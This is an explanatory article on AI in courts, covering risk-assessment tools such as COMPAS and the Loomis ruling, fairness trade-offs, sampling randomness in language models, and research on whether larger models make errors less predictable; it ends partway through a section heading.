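# Predictability and Human Oversight of AI in Judicial Decision-Making

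## What courts use AI for and what predictability means

Courts in many countries use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, predict how a case will end, search and summarize legal texts, and sort incoming files. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, keeps a public list of such tools. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 176 of them, most of them European, including 51 added in 2025. CEPEJ knew of no system that decides cases without any human supervision. It also found no evidence so far that AI makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate, although AI reportedly makes legal work faster.

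Two questions matter most for the people affected when courts use AI. The first is whether AI that learns from more data becomes harder to predict when courts apply it to legal cases. The second is whether people can stay in control of the outcome by combining interpretable models, whose workings a person can follow, with review by judges and clear responsibility.

### Four uses

A judge who sets bail has to guess whether the defendant will return to court and stay out of trouble until then. A risk assessment instrument turns facts about the defendant, such as age, current charges and criminal history, into a score that informs the guess. The Public Safety Assessment, an American tool for pretrial decisions, uses nine such factors. Judges and parole boards use similar scores at sentencing and when they consider early release. The best known is COMPAS, a commercial instrument that a defendant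 challenged before the Wisconsin Supreme Court.

Most of these instruments are AI only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe them as older statistical formulas, and they found only one advanced machine-learning system in live use, at Pennsylvania's parole board. A formula of this kind estimates the probability that a defendant will reoffend, and someone then has to choose the cut-off above which the defendant counts as high risk. Whether to set it at 20% or 45% is a policy choice. A lower cut-off flags more of the people who will reoffend, but also more of those who won't.

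Other tools work from past judgments. In Bulgaria, developers trained a model on anonymised court decisions that judges had selected from various fields of law. The model finds patterns, analyses new cases and drafts rulings, and CEPEJ expects it to include a function that detects divergent case law. Private companies sell predictions to litigants who want to know their chances of winning. Many predictors work on raw text, which Bex and Prakken see as a weakness in *Can Predictive Justice Improve the Predictability and Consistency of Judicial Decision-Making?* A predictor that relies on statistical links between words and outcomes can miss a small difference in wording that matters a great deal in law.

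The fastest growth is in language models, which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt (a question or instruction typed by the user). Of the 51 tools new to the CEPEJ list in 2025, 33 fell at least partly under decision support, a shift that CEPEJ connects with language models for research and drafting. For example, the Swiss system Chat-TF removes the names from a user's query, such as a request for a summary, sends the query to an outside chatbot, and puts the names back into the reply. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary of England and Wales, warns that a chatbot's output is the combination of words that the model computes as most likely, which may not be the most accurate answer.

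Courts use AI for case management, which covers registering cases, allocating them to judges, setting priorities and scheduling. LexNET, the platform Spanish lawyers use to file documents, scans each new document for names and identification details and fills in the form fields used to route it to the right court. Lawyers used to select those fields by hand.

### How a model learns, and why its answers vary

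Nobody writes out the rules that a learned model applies. Developers start with examples whose outcomes they know, let the model compute a prediction for each, measure the error, and adjust the model's internal values so that the error shrinks. They repeat this many times and then test the result on cases that played no part in the training. Winter (2022), in *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, describes a bail model that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues built in this way. Their data covered 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013, with each person's record and current offence, and they tested the model on more than 100,000 other cases. (The head count overstates what the model could learn from, since nobody can observe whether a defendant who stayed in jail would have fled.)

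Training data are the examples a model learns from, while model size is the number of adjustable values, or parameters, inside the model. A checklist with nine weighted factors has nine weights whether its makers fit them to data on ten thousand defendants or a million, so its training data can grow without changing its size. In language models, the two have usually grown together, along with the computing power used for training, and "scale" is the common word for all three. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes most earlier performance gains to that combined growth, and more of the recent gains to refinements after the initial training and extra computation at the time of use. Anyone who argues that scale makes AI less predictable therefore needs to specify which of the three they mean.

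A language model can also give two different answers to one prompt, and this has a more mundane cause. The model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out the steps. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score *z*. A formula converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

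The software then usually draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, a step known as sampling. *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness enters. In their worked example four candidates have the scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and only the temperature changes:

| Temperature | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
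| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

Suppose a draft sentence begins "The appeal is" and the two most likely next words are "dismissed" and "allowed". At a temperature of 1, the next word would be "dismissed" in about 64 runs out of 100 and "allowed" in about 20. The model computes each later word from the text so far, including the word chosen here, so the reasons that follow will tend to fit that word.

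A court that sets the software's temperature to zero removes most of the randomness from the answers, but probably not all of it. At that setting the software normally takes the top-scoring token every time, so the answer should repeat exactly, and it often does. However, *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how busy servers process requests in batches, how the batch affects the order in which the computer adds numbers, and how the resulting rounding differences can reverse the ranking of two nearly tied tokens.

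*AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) attributes the unpredictability of language models to their taking in new data and training on their own output. That could explain why a service answers differently after an update, but not why the same version gives two different answers on the same afternoon, because, as Hydari and Iqbal note, a version's learned values stay fixed while people use it.

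### Why the law wants predictability

Legal systems valued predictability long before computers. One reason is equality, because a court that punishes one person and releases another who did the same thing in the same circumstances should explain why. The other reason is that predictability helps people plan. A shopkeeper who signs a lease or dismisses an employee needs some idea of how a court would rule in a dispute, and two parties who can both foresee the ruling may settle and avoid a trial.

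Bex and Prakken distinguish three things that people may mean when they call judging predictable. The first is that different judges would decide the same case the same way. The second, which is a stronger demand, is that courts decide similar cases alike. The third is that someone who bets on rulings would do well over many bets. Rulings can be unpredictable in this third sense even where courts decide similar cases alike, because few cases resemble one another.

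Bex and Prakken consider what would happen if every judge had to follow the same prediction tool. Any two judges would then agree on any case, but any mistakes in earlier rulings would become fixed in law. The tool's measured accuracy would rise to 100%, because its predictions would be compared with rulings that copied them.

Following the tool might still produce fewer wrong decisions overall than letting judges weigh each case. Banks lend this way, sorting customers into classes and accepting that they will sometimes refuse a reliable person whose class looks bad. Bex and Prakken do not object in principle to courts doing the same, provided that research shows a lower error rate and that the legal system's goal is to reduce errors over the long run. They doubt the second condition because they think that most legal procedure aims at justice in the individual case and that a party is entitled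 to have the judge look at the particulars.

All of that concerns the predictability of courts. An AI system is predictable to the extent that a person can say in advance what it will output for a given case. The two kinds of predictability can differ, because a tool that predicts rulings can itself be hard to predict.

### A repeatable answer can be wrong

In an invented case, a tenant moves out and the landlord keeps the deposit. The statute gives landlords 30 days to send an itemised list of damage, and a landlord who misses the deadline must return the money. This landlord sent the list on day 40, so the tenant should win.

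A clerk gives an AI system the case ten times in identical words, and each time it answers that the landlord wins. The system is perfectly stable, meaning that it gives the same answer to the identical question, but that answer is wrong. The clerk then changes the tenant's name, replaces "kept" with "withheld", and adds that the tenant drives a red car. The system still answers that the landlord wins, so it is also robust, at least here, meaning that its answer stays the same under changes that should not matter.

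Until last year the deadline was 45 days, and nearly all the rulings in the training data apply that old rule, so the system is less accurate on new cases than on older ones. This loss of accuracy over time is called temporal drift, and repeating the question will never reveal it. Yet a lawyer who knew about the 45-day rule could have predicted every one of the system's answers. The system is therefore predictable to someone with the right knowledge, even though its answer would make the tenant lose the deposit.

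Now suppose that a second system gets the case right in seven runs out of ten. It is more accurate on this case than the first system and far less stable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose a measure that brings out the difference. If *p* is the share of repeated runs that succeed, the consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². The system that is wrong ten times out of ten scores a perfect 1, exactly as if it had been right ten times. The one that is right seven times scores 0.16. (Rabanser and colleagues reserve the word "predictability" for something narrower, namely whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right.)

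Rabanser and colleagues observe that an overall accuracy figure cannot distinguish a system that fails on particular tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. If a tool goes wrong only where the landlord's list came late, the judge can learn to check those cases by hand, whereas random errors could be in any case.

Accuracy can also mislead when reoffending is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that if fewer than 5% of arrested people reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending would be right more than 95% of the time and would be useless. Researchers therefore often report the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect ranking. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values between 0.64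 and 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. These instruments have real predictive power, but they still misclassify many defendants.

### Seeing inside, reviewing and answering for the result

A system can be repeatable and still wrong, so someone has to be able to catch its mistakes. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can see which inputs produced an output and how. With a published nine-factor checklist, a defence lawyer can recalculate the score and find a wrongly recorded conviction. The New York bail model cannot be checked this way because it combines a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that this opacity may be one reason courts have seldom adopted machine-learning instruments.

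A language model will write out reasons on request, but a plausible reason may not be a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what produced the output. Winter raises the same doubt about human judges, whose published reasons give the losing side grounds for an appeal without necessarily revealing how the judge reached the result. The comparison is only partly fair, because a judge's stated reasons have to hold up legally before a higher court, however the judge reached the decision. Bex and Prakken want something similar from predictors. They argue that a prediction alone is of no use to a judge, and that only an explanation in legal terms, which the judge can assess on its merits, might be useful.

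Human review means that a judge examines an AI output, and can reject it, before it affects a case. An override is a judge's decision against the tool's recommendation. The well-known danger is automation bias, relying on a machine's advice more than the evidence for it warrants. Bex and Prakken fear that judges who must consult a predictor would feel pressure to accept its answer and would think less hard about the case, though they argue this without measurements. Judges could also rely on a tool too little. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that even a very accurate recommendation changes little if judges routinely disregard it.

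Accountability requires an identifiable person or body who must answer for a decision, and a way to challenge and correct it. Courts have found it fairly easy to identify who is responsible. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's guidance for England and Wales, judges are personally responsible for everything issued in their name and should always read the underlying documents. The Judiciary's October 2026 *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* commits the courts to AI that supports judicial decisions without replacing them. Giving people a way to challenge decisions is harder. Winter notes that when a company keeps its scoring formula as a trade secret, a person harmed by the score cannot understand a flaw in the design, let alone contest it, even if a judge has signed the decision.

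## COMPAS and the sentencing of Eric Loomis

The best-known ruling on a secret scoring formula is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It concerned COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Northpointe, now called Equivant, designed COMPAS to help corrections departments place and supervise offenders and plan their treatment. Judges only later began to receive its scores at sentencing.

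### What COMPAS takes in and what it puts out

An assessment starts from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, put the questionnaire at 137 items. Some cover facts such as past arrests, while others ask for opinions, for example how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software combines groups of answers into subscales, multiplies each subscale by a weight and adds up the results. For violent reoffending, the company has published this form:

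raw score = −(*w*₁ × age) − (*w*₂ × age at first arrest) + (*w*₃ × history of violence) + (*w*₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (*w*₅ × history of noncompliance)

The minus signs mean that older defendants and those first arrested at a later age get lower scores. The three subscales use 26 questionnaire items in total. COMPAS also produces a separate assessment of needs, such as housing or drug treatment.

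A raw score means little by itself, so the software compares it with the scores of a reference population, called the norm group, and converts it to a number from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026). The judge in Loomis's case saw a chart with three bars, one each for pretrial risk, general reoffending and violent reoffending.

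Equivant treats the weights as a trade secret. Its documentation lists the questions behind each subscale but not how the answers are combined into a score. A defendant who knows all their answers therefore still cannot calculate their score.

COMPAS gives the same result every time it receives the same answers. Rudin and colleagues point out that its scores come straight from a computer program and should contain no noise apart from typing errors. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) traces the pretrial scale to a sample of only 2,831 felony defendants from one county in Michigan. If outsiders cannot predict the score COMPAS will give a person, the reason is secrecy rather than the amount of training data.

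### The sentence

Prosecutors in La Crosse County, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting and charged him with five offences. He denied any part in the shooting and said he drove the car only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the prosecution dropped the other three charges, but the judge could still take them into account at sentencing.

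The pre-sentence report included Loomis's COMPAS scores, which were high on all three risk scales, and a warning that risk scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor cited the scores anyway as factors in choosing the sentence. Judge Scott Horne told Loomis that he had been identified through COMPAS as a high risk to the community, and ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision and the risk assessment. The two consecutive sentences, which could have totaled up to seventeen and a half years, came to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

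Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that a court looking at the bar charts doesn't know how COMPAS compares a defendant with other people, or even whether those people come from Wisconsin, New York or California. Judge Horne answered that he had used the scores to corroborate his own findings and would have imposed the same sentence without them. The state's court of appeals then asked the Wisconsin Supreme Court to decide whether using COMPAS at sentencing violated the constitutional right to due process, meaning a fair legal procedure.

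### What the court decided

Loomis mainly argued that the hidden weights violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. He compared his position to that of the defendant in *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), where the US Supreme Court found a violation of due process because a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on information that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court disagreed because Loomis and the judge had the same report, which listed 21 questions with his answers (12 earlier arrests, for example). He could check those answers and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

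He also argued that by using COMPAS, the court had sentenced him as a member of a group. Thompson had compared the tool to car insurance, which insurers price by category of driver. Wisconsin's corrections guidance acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failed supervision would score medium or high for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence. The court accepted that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems, but thought the score gave judges useful extra information when it was one factor among several.

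Loomis's last argument was about gender. He believed that COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it scored men and women alike and then compared each person with a norm group of the same sex. The parties could not settle the point because the formula was secret. The court ruled that either use of gender was acceptable, since men and women reoffend at different rates and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both. It added that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. The court did not rule on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because he had not made a separate claim under it.

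On July 13, 2016, the court upheld the sentence and restricted how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. The scores may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Every pre-sentence report with COMPAS scores must carry these limits and five warnings:

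- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
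- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions by corrections departments, not for sentencing.

Two of the limits are hard to apply together. A judge may weigh the score when assessing whether community supervision would be safe, but the score must not determine whether the offender goes to prison, and an offender who cannot be supervised safely will usually be sent there. The court avoided this difficulty in Loomis's case by finding, from the sentencing transcript and Horne's own later account, that Horne had given the score little or no weight. In a separate opinion, Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to make the rule more precise by saying that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. An appeal court can tell which of the two a judge did only from what the judge chose to say.

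The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal on June 26, 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in force but did not make it binding nationwide.

### Checking a score with only a warning

If the report had listed 12 arrests when the true number was 2, Loomis could have proved the mistake from court records. But neither his lawyer nor the judge could have worked out how much it had raised his score unless someone ran the company's software again. If all 21 answers had been right but the program had applied a weight wrongly, nothing in the report would have revealed the error.

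A judge who is warned that the weights are secret knows that such a mistake is possible but gets no help in finding one. Similarly, a judge who takes the warning about minority offenders seriously still doesn't know whether to read a particular defendant's 8 as a 5, a 7 or an 8. The warnings can make judges more cautious, which was the court's stated aim. They limit a score's influence but don't make it easier to verify. Freeman (2016) argued in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court had failed to protect due process.

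Like the trial judge, the justices had little information about how COMPAS works. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers about this and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief, but the court had refused it over her dissent. She would have required trial judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. That would give an appeal court more to review, though a trial judge could draw only on general studies of COMPAS, not on the calculation for the individual defendant.

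Warnings also go out of date. *COMPAS Wisconsin norming*, a staff memo from the Wisconsin Department of Corrections, scheduled a switch from national to Wisconsin norm groups for January 25, 2016, almost six months before the court warned judges about a national sample. The state had by then collected more than 250,000 assessments. According to March 2017 minutes on its website, the department had made the change. Norming only determines where a raw score falls on the scale from 1 to 10, whereas a validation study tests whether people with high scores reoffend more often. But the change matters for predictability, because two people with identical answers could receive different scores if one was assessed before the switch and the other after it, even though the formula's weights had not changed.

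### How well the scores predict

Studies of these tools mostly report the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. An AUC of 0.70 means that, given one person who reoffended and one who did not, the tool ranks the reoffender as higher risk 70 times out of 100. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments, including COMPAS.

In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (2022), Fazel, Burghart and colleagues reviewed 36 studies with 597,665 participants. In independent studies of more than 500 people, the AUC ranged from 0.57, slightly better than a coin toss, to 0.75. Small studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers tended to overstate the tools' performance. A court deciding how far to trust a score should therefore ask who tested the tool and on how many people.

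The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk. A tool that gave everyone who will reoffend a 90% risk and everyone else an 80% risk would have a perfect AUC of 1, yet a judge would read that even the lowest-risk defendants will probably reoffend. Calibration has to be checked separately. If a tool is well calibrated, about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk will reoffend. Fazel and colleagues found that most studies reported little besides the AUC.

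The evidence on COMPAS was mixed at the time of Loomis's case. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's inmates and could not recommend it for use on individuals. A second California study, in 2010, found that the general score reached an AUC of 0.70, the conventional standard, but the violence score did not. New York found its accuracy satisfactory. The Wisconsin Supreme Court described these studies and said it was in no position to judge the science. An AUC around 0.70 is useful to a department that has to sort thousands of people into levels of supervision, but it is much weaker support for a decision about one person's liberty.

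### ProPublica and the conflict over fairness

Seven weeks before the ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), which reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. A companion article, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants did over the next two years. It found that predictions of reoffending were right 61% of the time and predictions of violent reoffending only 20%.

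COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. These percentages are its false positive rates. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have had a low score.

Northpointe replied that the scores were equally calibrated for Black and white defendants. Defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race, so a judge could interpret a 7 the same way for both groups.

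Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. In one group of 100 people, 50 reoffend, and in another group of 100, 30 do. A tool labels 60% of the reoffenders in each group as high-risk. In each group, 60% of its high-risk labels are also correct, which serves here as a simple stand-in for equal calibration.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 30 | 18 |
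| All high-risk labels | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong high-risk labels | 20 | 12 |
| People who do not reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A high-risk label means the same thing in both groups, yet a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one. The general relationship is:

false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *c*

Here *p* is the share of the group that reoffends, *v* the share of high-risk labels that are correct, and *c* the share of reoffenders whom the tool labels high-risk. If *v* and *c* are equal across groups but *p* differs, the false positive rates must also differ, unless the tool never gives a wrong high-risk label. Suppose the tool still labeled 60% of reoffenders high-risk in both groups but had a false positive rate of 17% in both. Its high-risk labels would then be correct about 78% of the time in group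 A and 60% in group B, so the same label would indicate a different chance of reoffending depending on the defendant's group.

More training data cannot remove this conflict as long as the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ and the tool makes mistakes. Someone has to choose which kind of equality matters more, and with COMPAS neither the legislature nor the court made that choice openly.

Rudin and colleagues also object to ProPublica's statistical model, which suggested that being Black raised a person's score even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. The model assumed that the score falls in a straight line with age, as the company's documentation indicates. To test this, Rudin and colleagues looked at the lowest raw score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history before their current arrest. If the documentation were right, these scores would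 form a straight line, but each extra year lowers the general score by 0.056 up to about age 33 and by only 0.021 after 50. After removing this curve from the scores, they found that COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race.

This criticism does not apply to the gap in false positive rates, which can be calculated without such a model. Rudin and colleagues also cannot confirm their reconstruction, because only Equivant can compare it with the real formula. Researchers have argued for years about the form of that formula, and Equivant could settle the dispute by publishing it.

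### Simple models that anyone can read

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, found that a formula using only age and number of past convictions predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. Justice Abrahamson's opinion in the Wisconsin case cites a similar result from a 2014 study, in which a model using only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS.

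Rudin and colleagues conclude that courts do not need secret formulas. Some of the models they cite are so short that a judge could memorise them and work out a score without a calculator. With such a model, Loomis could have corrected an arrest count and shown the court the new score immediately. Defenders of secrecy argue that companies will not invest in research that competitors can copy. Rudin and colleagues answer that academics already build equally good models at no cost to the courts. Their answer applies less well to maintenance, because somebody has to pay for the regular testing and updating these tools need.

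A readable formula can still rest on bad data. Suppose two men carry drugs equally often, but police patrol one man's street every night and the other's once a month. The first man will be arrested more often. An open scoring sheet will show that his arrests added three points, but not that heavier patrols led to the extra arrests. Patrols also affect the outcome the model learns to predict, because studies often count a new arrest as reoffending. A tool can therefore appear well calibrated in both neighbourhoods even though it is partly predicting where the police will be.

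Leaving race out of the formula does not solve this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white defendants, so age carries some information about race. Rudin and colleagues found that a model based on age alone was as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure. Clerical mistakes can also occur in transparent systems. Rudin and colleagues mention one such scoring system in which an error contributed to the release of a man who committed a murder while on bail. Openness does let more people find these errors. In Florida, Rudin and colleagues identified many people with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores but could not tell whether those scores were mistakes.

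### COMPAS and the Loomis rule in 2025 and 2026

COMPAS is still widely used. Severson wrote in a January 2026 draft report that hundreds of American jurisdictions use it for pretrial, sentencing and correctional decisions, and that its weights are still proprietary. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections' *COMPAS* page describes it as the state's tool for assessing offenders from arrest to discharge.

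Severson's own study tested COMPAS on 40,170 bookings at a jail in New Mexico, where staff use it to assign security levels. The AUC for predicting misconduct inside the jail, not reoffending, was 0.585. This probably understates the tool's accuracy, because the analysis used three broad security levels instead of the full score. The error rates depended on the cut-off. Counting only maximum-security inmates as high risk caught 8.8% of the bookings that led to misconduct and wrongly flagged about 4% of the others. Including medium-security inmates caught 72% and wrongly flagged 57%.

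The law has changed little since 2016. According to Lu (2025), there is still relatively little precedent on the constitutional limits of these tools, and *Loomis* is its foundation even though only one state's court decided it. In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, its announcement of the ruling, the company Equivant told customers that Wisconsin could continue to use COMPAS to aid judges with sentencing. Courts in other states can demand more, including disclosure of the weights.

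## Whether larger models and more data make errors less predictable

Nobody outside the company can predict a COMPAS score, but publishing the weights would make that possible. Language models are harder to predict. Even developers who can look up every weight often cannot say what a model will output for a given prompt. One explanation is that the models and their training data have become too large for anyone to foresee the results. If so, courts will get systems that are better on average but harder to check.

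### The case that scale reduces predictability

The makers of a nine-factor checklist can calculate its score for every possible input, but a language model accepts any text. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, argued that developers may therefore release models without knowing most of what they can do, and that larger models tend to be harder to characterise than smaller ones. One of their examples is AI Dungeon, a fantasy game whose makers adapted the language model GPT-3 for role-playing. The game still ran on a general model, so players could get it to discuss any topic by typing the right things. Likewise, a court that buys a tool for summarising contracts may get a model that will also estimate whether a witness is lying if a clerk asks it to.

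One view is that broader training data makes errors less predictable, because each new kind of text can add behaviours that testers don't anticipate and so can't test for. Testing a small version first is a partial remedy, since some abilities appear only in large models.

More data also makes it harder to trace an answer to its sources. If a model trained on a thousand rulings gives a strange answer about rental deposits, a developer can read the rulings that mention deposits, but nobody can do that for a model trained on trillions of words. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) estimated how much training data contributed to models of several sizes and found that the contributions tended to be smaller in larger models. This is consistent with the concern that answers become harder to trace, but the difference may partly reflect training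 settings that also varied with size.

### Why more data usually steadies a model

Statistics gives good reason to expect more data to make errors more predictable. Suppose 30% of defendants in a county reoffend and a researcher estimates that rate from a random sample. With 100 defendants, the estimate will be within 9 percentage points of the true rate about 19 times out of 20. With 10,000, it will be within 0.9 points equally often. A model's weights are also estimates, so they normally vary less when developers fit them to data on more people from the same population.

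Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, showed how much predictions can depend on the sample. They trained 100 simple models in the same way on different subsamples of the COMPAS data. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend. For another person the models split evenly, so the prediction depended on which subsample the developer happened to draw. With random forests, a more flexible method that combines many decision trees, the predictions for nearly a quarter of people were essentially arbitrary in this sense. A court would never notice, because it gets only one of the possible models, which gives the same answer every time.

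Extra data steadies a model in this way only if it comes from the same source as the cases the model will face. Old rulings that apply a repealed deadline won't help with the new one. In *Machine intelligence in court*, Karnow (2022), a retired judge, adds that more variable data requires larger samples, and that judging varies a great deal. He gives the example of summary judgment, where a court decides a case without a trial. The court grants or denies the request, but the result can depend on many rulings about evidence and on scores of facts that one side says are undisputed. A large collection of rulings may therefore contain few examples of any one problem.

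For language models, the main evidence that scale helps comes from scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The best known is the Chinchilla law:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model's probabilities fit text it has not seen. *N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model and dataset became, and the other letters are constants. If β were 0.1, for example, ten times as much data would shrink the last term by about a fifth. This progress is slow, but developers can forecast it before they pay for the training. Ganguli and colleagues accept all this, and compare data, model size and computing power to ingredients in a chemical reaction, where too little of one limits the result. They claim that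 average performance improves predictably, while particular abilities and outputs remain hard to foresee.

### How a smooth average can hide a sudden change

How much a model's overall performance will improve with scale can be predictable even when its performance on a specific task is not, just as a forecaster can be sure July will be warmer than January without knowing the temperature on July 9. In tests that Ganguli and colleagues cite, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

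If addition were one of a thousand equally weighted tasks, a jump in accuracy from 1% to 80% would raise the average by only 0.08 percentage points. The average can also hide a large drop. A supplier might replace its model with one that is 0.1 percentage points more accurate on 999 kinds of legal question but falls from 95% to 15% on questions about deposit deadlines. The average would still rise slightly, so a court that looked only at the average would approve the update.

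Ganguli and colleagues also tested language models on predicting reoffending, a task they chose because they think language models should not do it. They used ProPublica's records on more than 7,000 Florida defendants and short descriptions of each defendant that Dressel and Farid had shown to human volunteers. They gave these to models of increasing size, along with a few solved examples. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

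They then divided the false positive rate for Black defendants by the rate for white defendants, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. COMPAS had a ratio of 1.92. The largest language model had a ratio of 1.5 without race in the description and 2.21 with it. Despite the higher ratio, the model's false positive rates with race included were well below those of COMPAS, at about 30% for Black defendants and 12.6% for white defendants. These published rates do not quite reproduce the ratio of 2.21. Since the model was also slightly less accurate overall, it presumably missed more of the people who did reoffend.

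Nobody had trained these models to predict crime, so the result is good evidence that a general model can have abilities its makers never looked for. It is weaker evidence that errors become erratic. Accuracy rose with model size, and the racial gap grew smoothly from about 12 billion parameters upward, so the pattern was fairly regular once someone thought to test for it. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, so its accuracy figures are a poor guide to what current models could do.

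### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A more direct test is to ask whether the errors that remain in larger models are consistent or vary from run to run. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by splitting error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the correct award in a damages claim is €10,000, and a system that gets the question twice answers €12,000 and then €16,000. In thousands of euros, the average answer is 14, so the bias is 4 and its square is 16. Each answer lies 2 away from the average, so the variance is 4. The average squared error is (2² + 6²) / 2 = 20, which is the sum of the two parts. A lawyer could learn to expect the bias, since the system tends to award €4,000 too much, but not the variance. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, here 20%. (Answers A and C on a multiple-choice test have no average,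 so for those tests Hägele and colleagues used a related formula based on probabilities.)

Statisticians traditionally study variance by retraining a model on different data, as Cooper and colleagues did. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and, in most experiments, ran it at least 30 times on every question. Each run used a new random seed, the number that starts the software's random choices. On the two multiple-choice tests, the example questions in the prompt also changed each time. The variance on those tests therefore combines how much answers change when the prompt stays identical with how much they depend on the examples, and a court would want to separate the two.

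To compare model sizes, Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, as a stand-in for difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. On easy questions, the remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias shrank faster than variance, so error-incoherence tended to rise with size, though the researchers describe this trend as noisy.

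Reasoning length had a clearer effect than model size. Questions that led to longer reasoning produced more inconsistent errors. The blog post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* objects that this experiment does not settle the conclusion, and Hägele and colleagues themselves note that questions that lead to longer reasoning are also harder. In a better comparison, they split many runs of the same question at the median length. The longer runs had more inconsistent errors, with similar accuracy.

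### A growing share of a shrinking error

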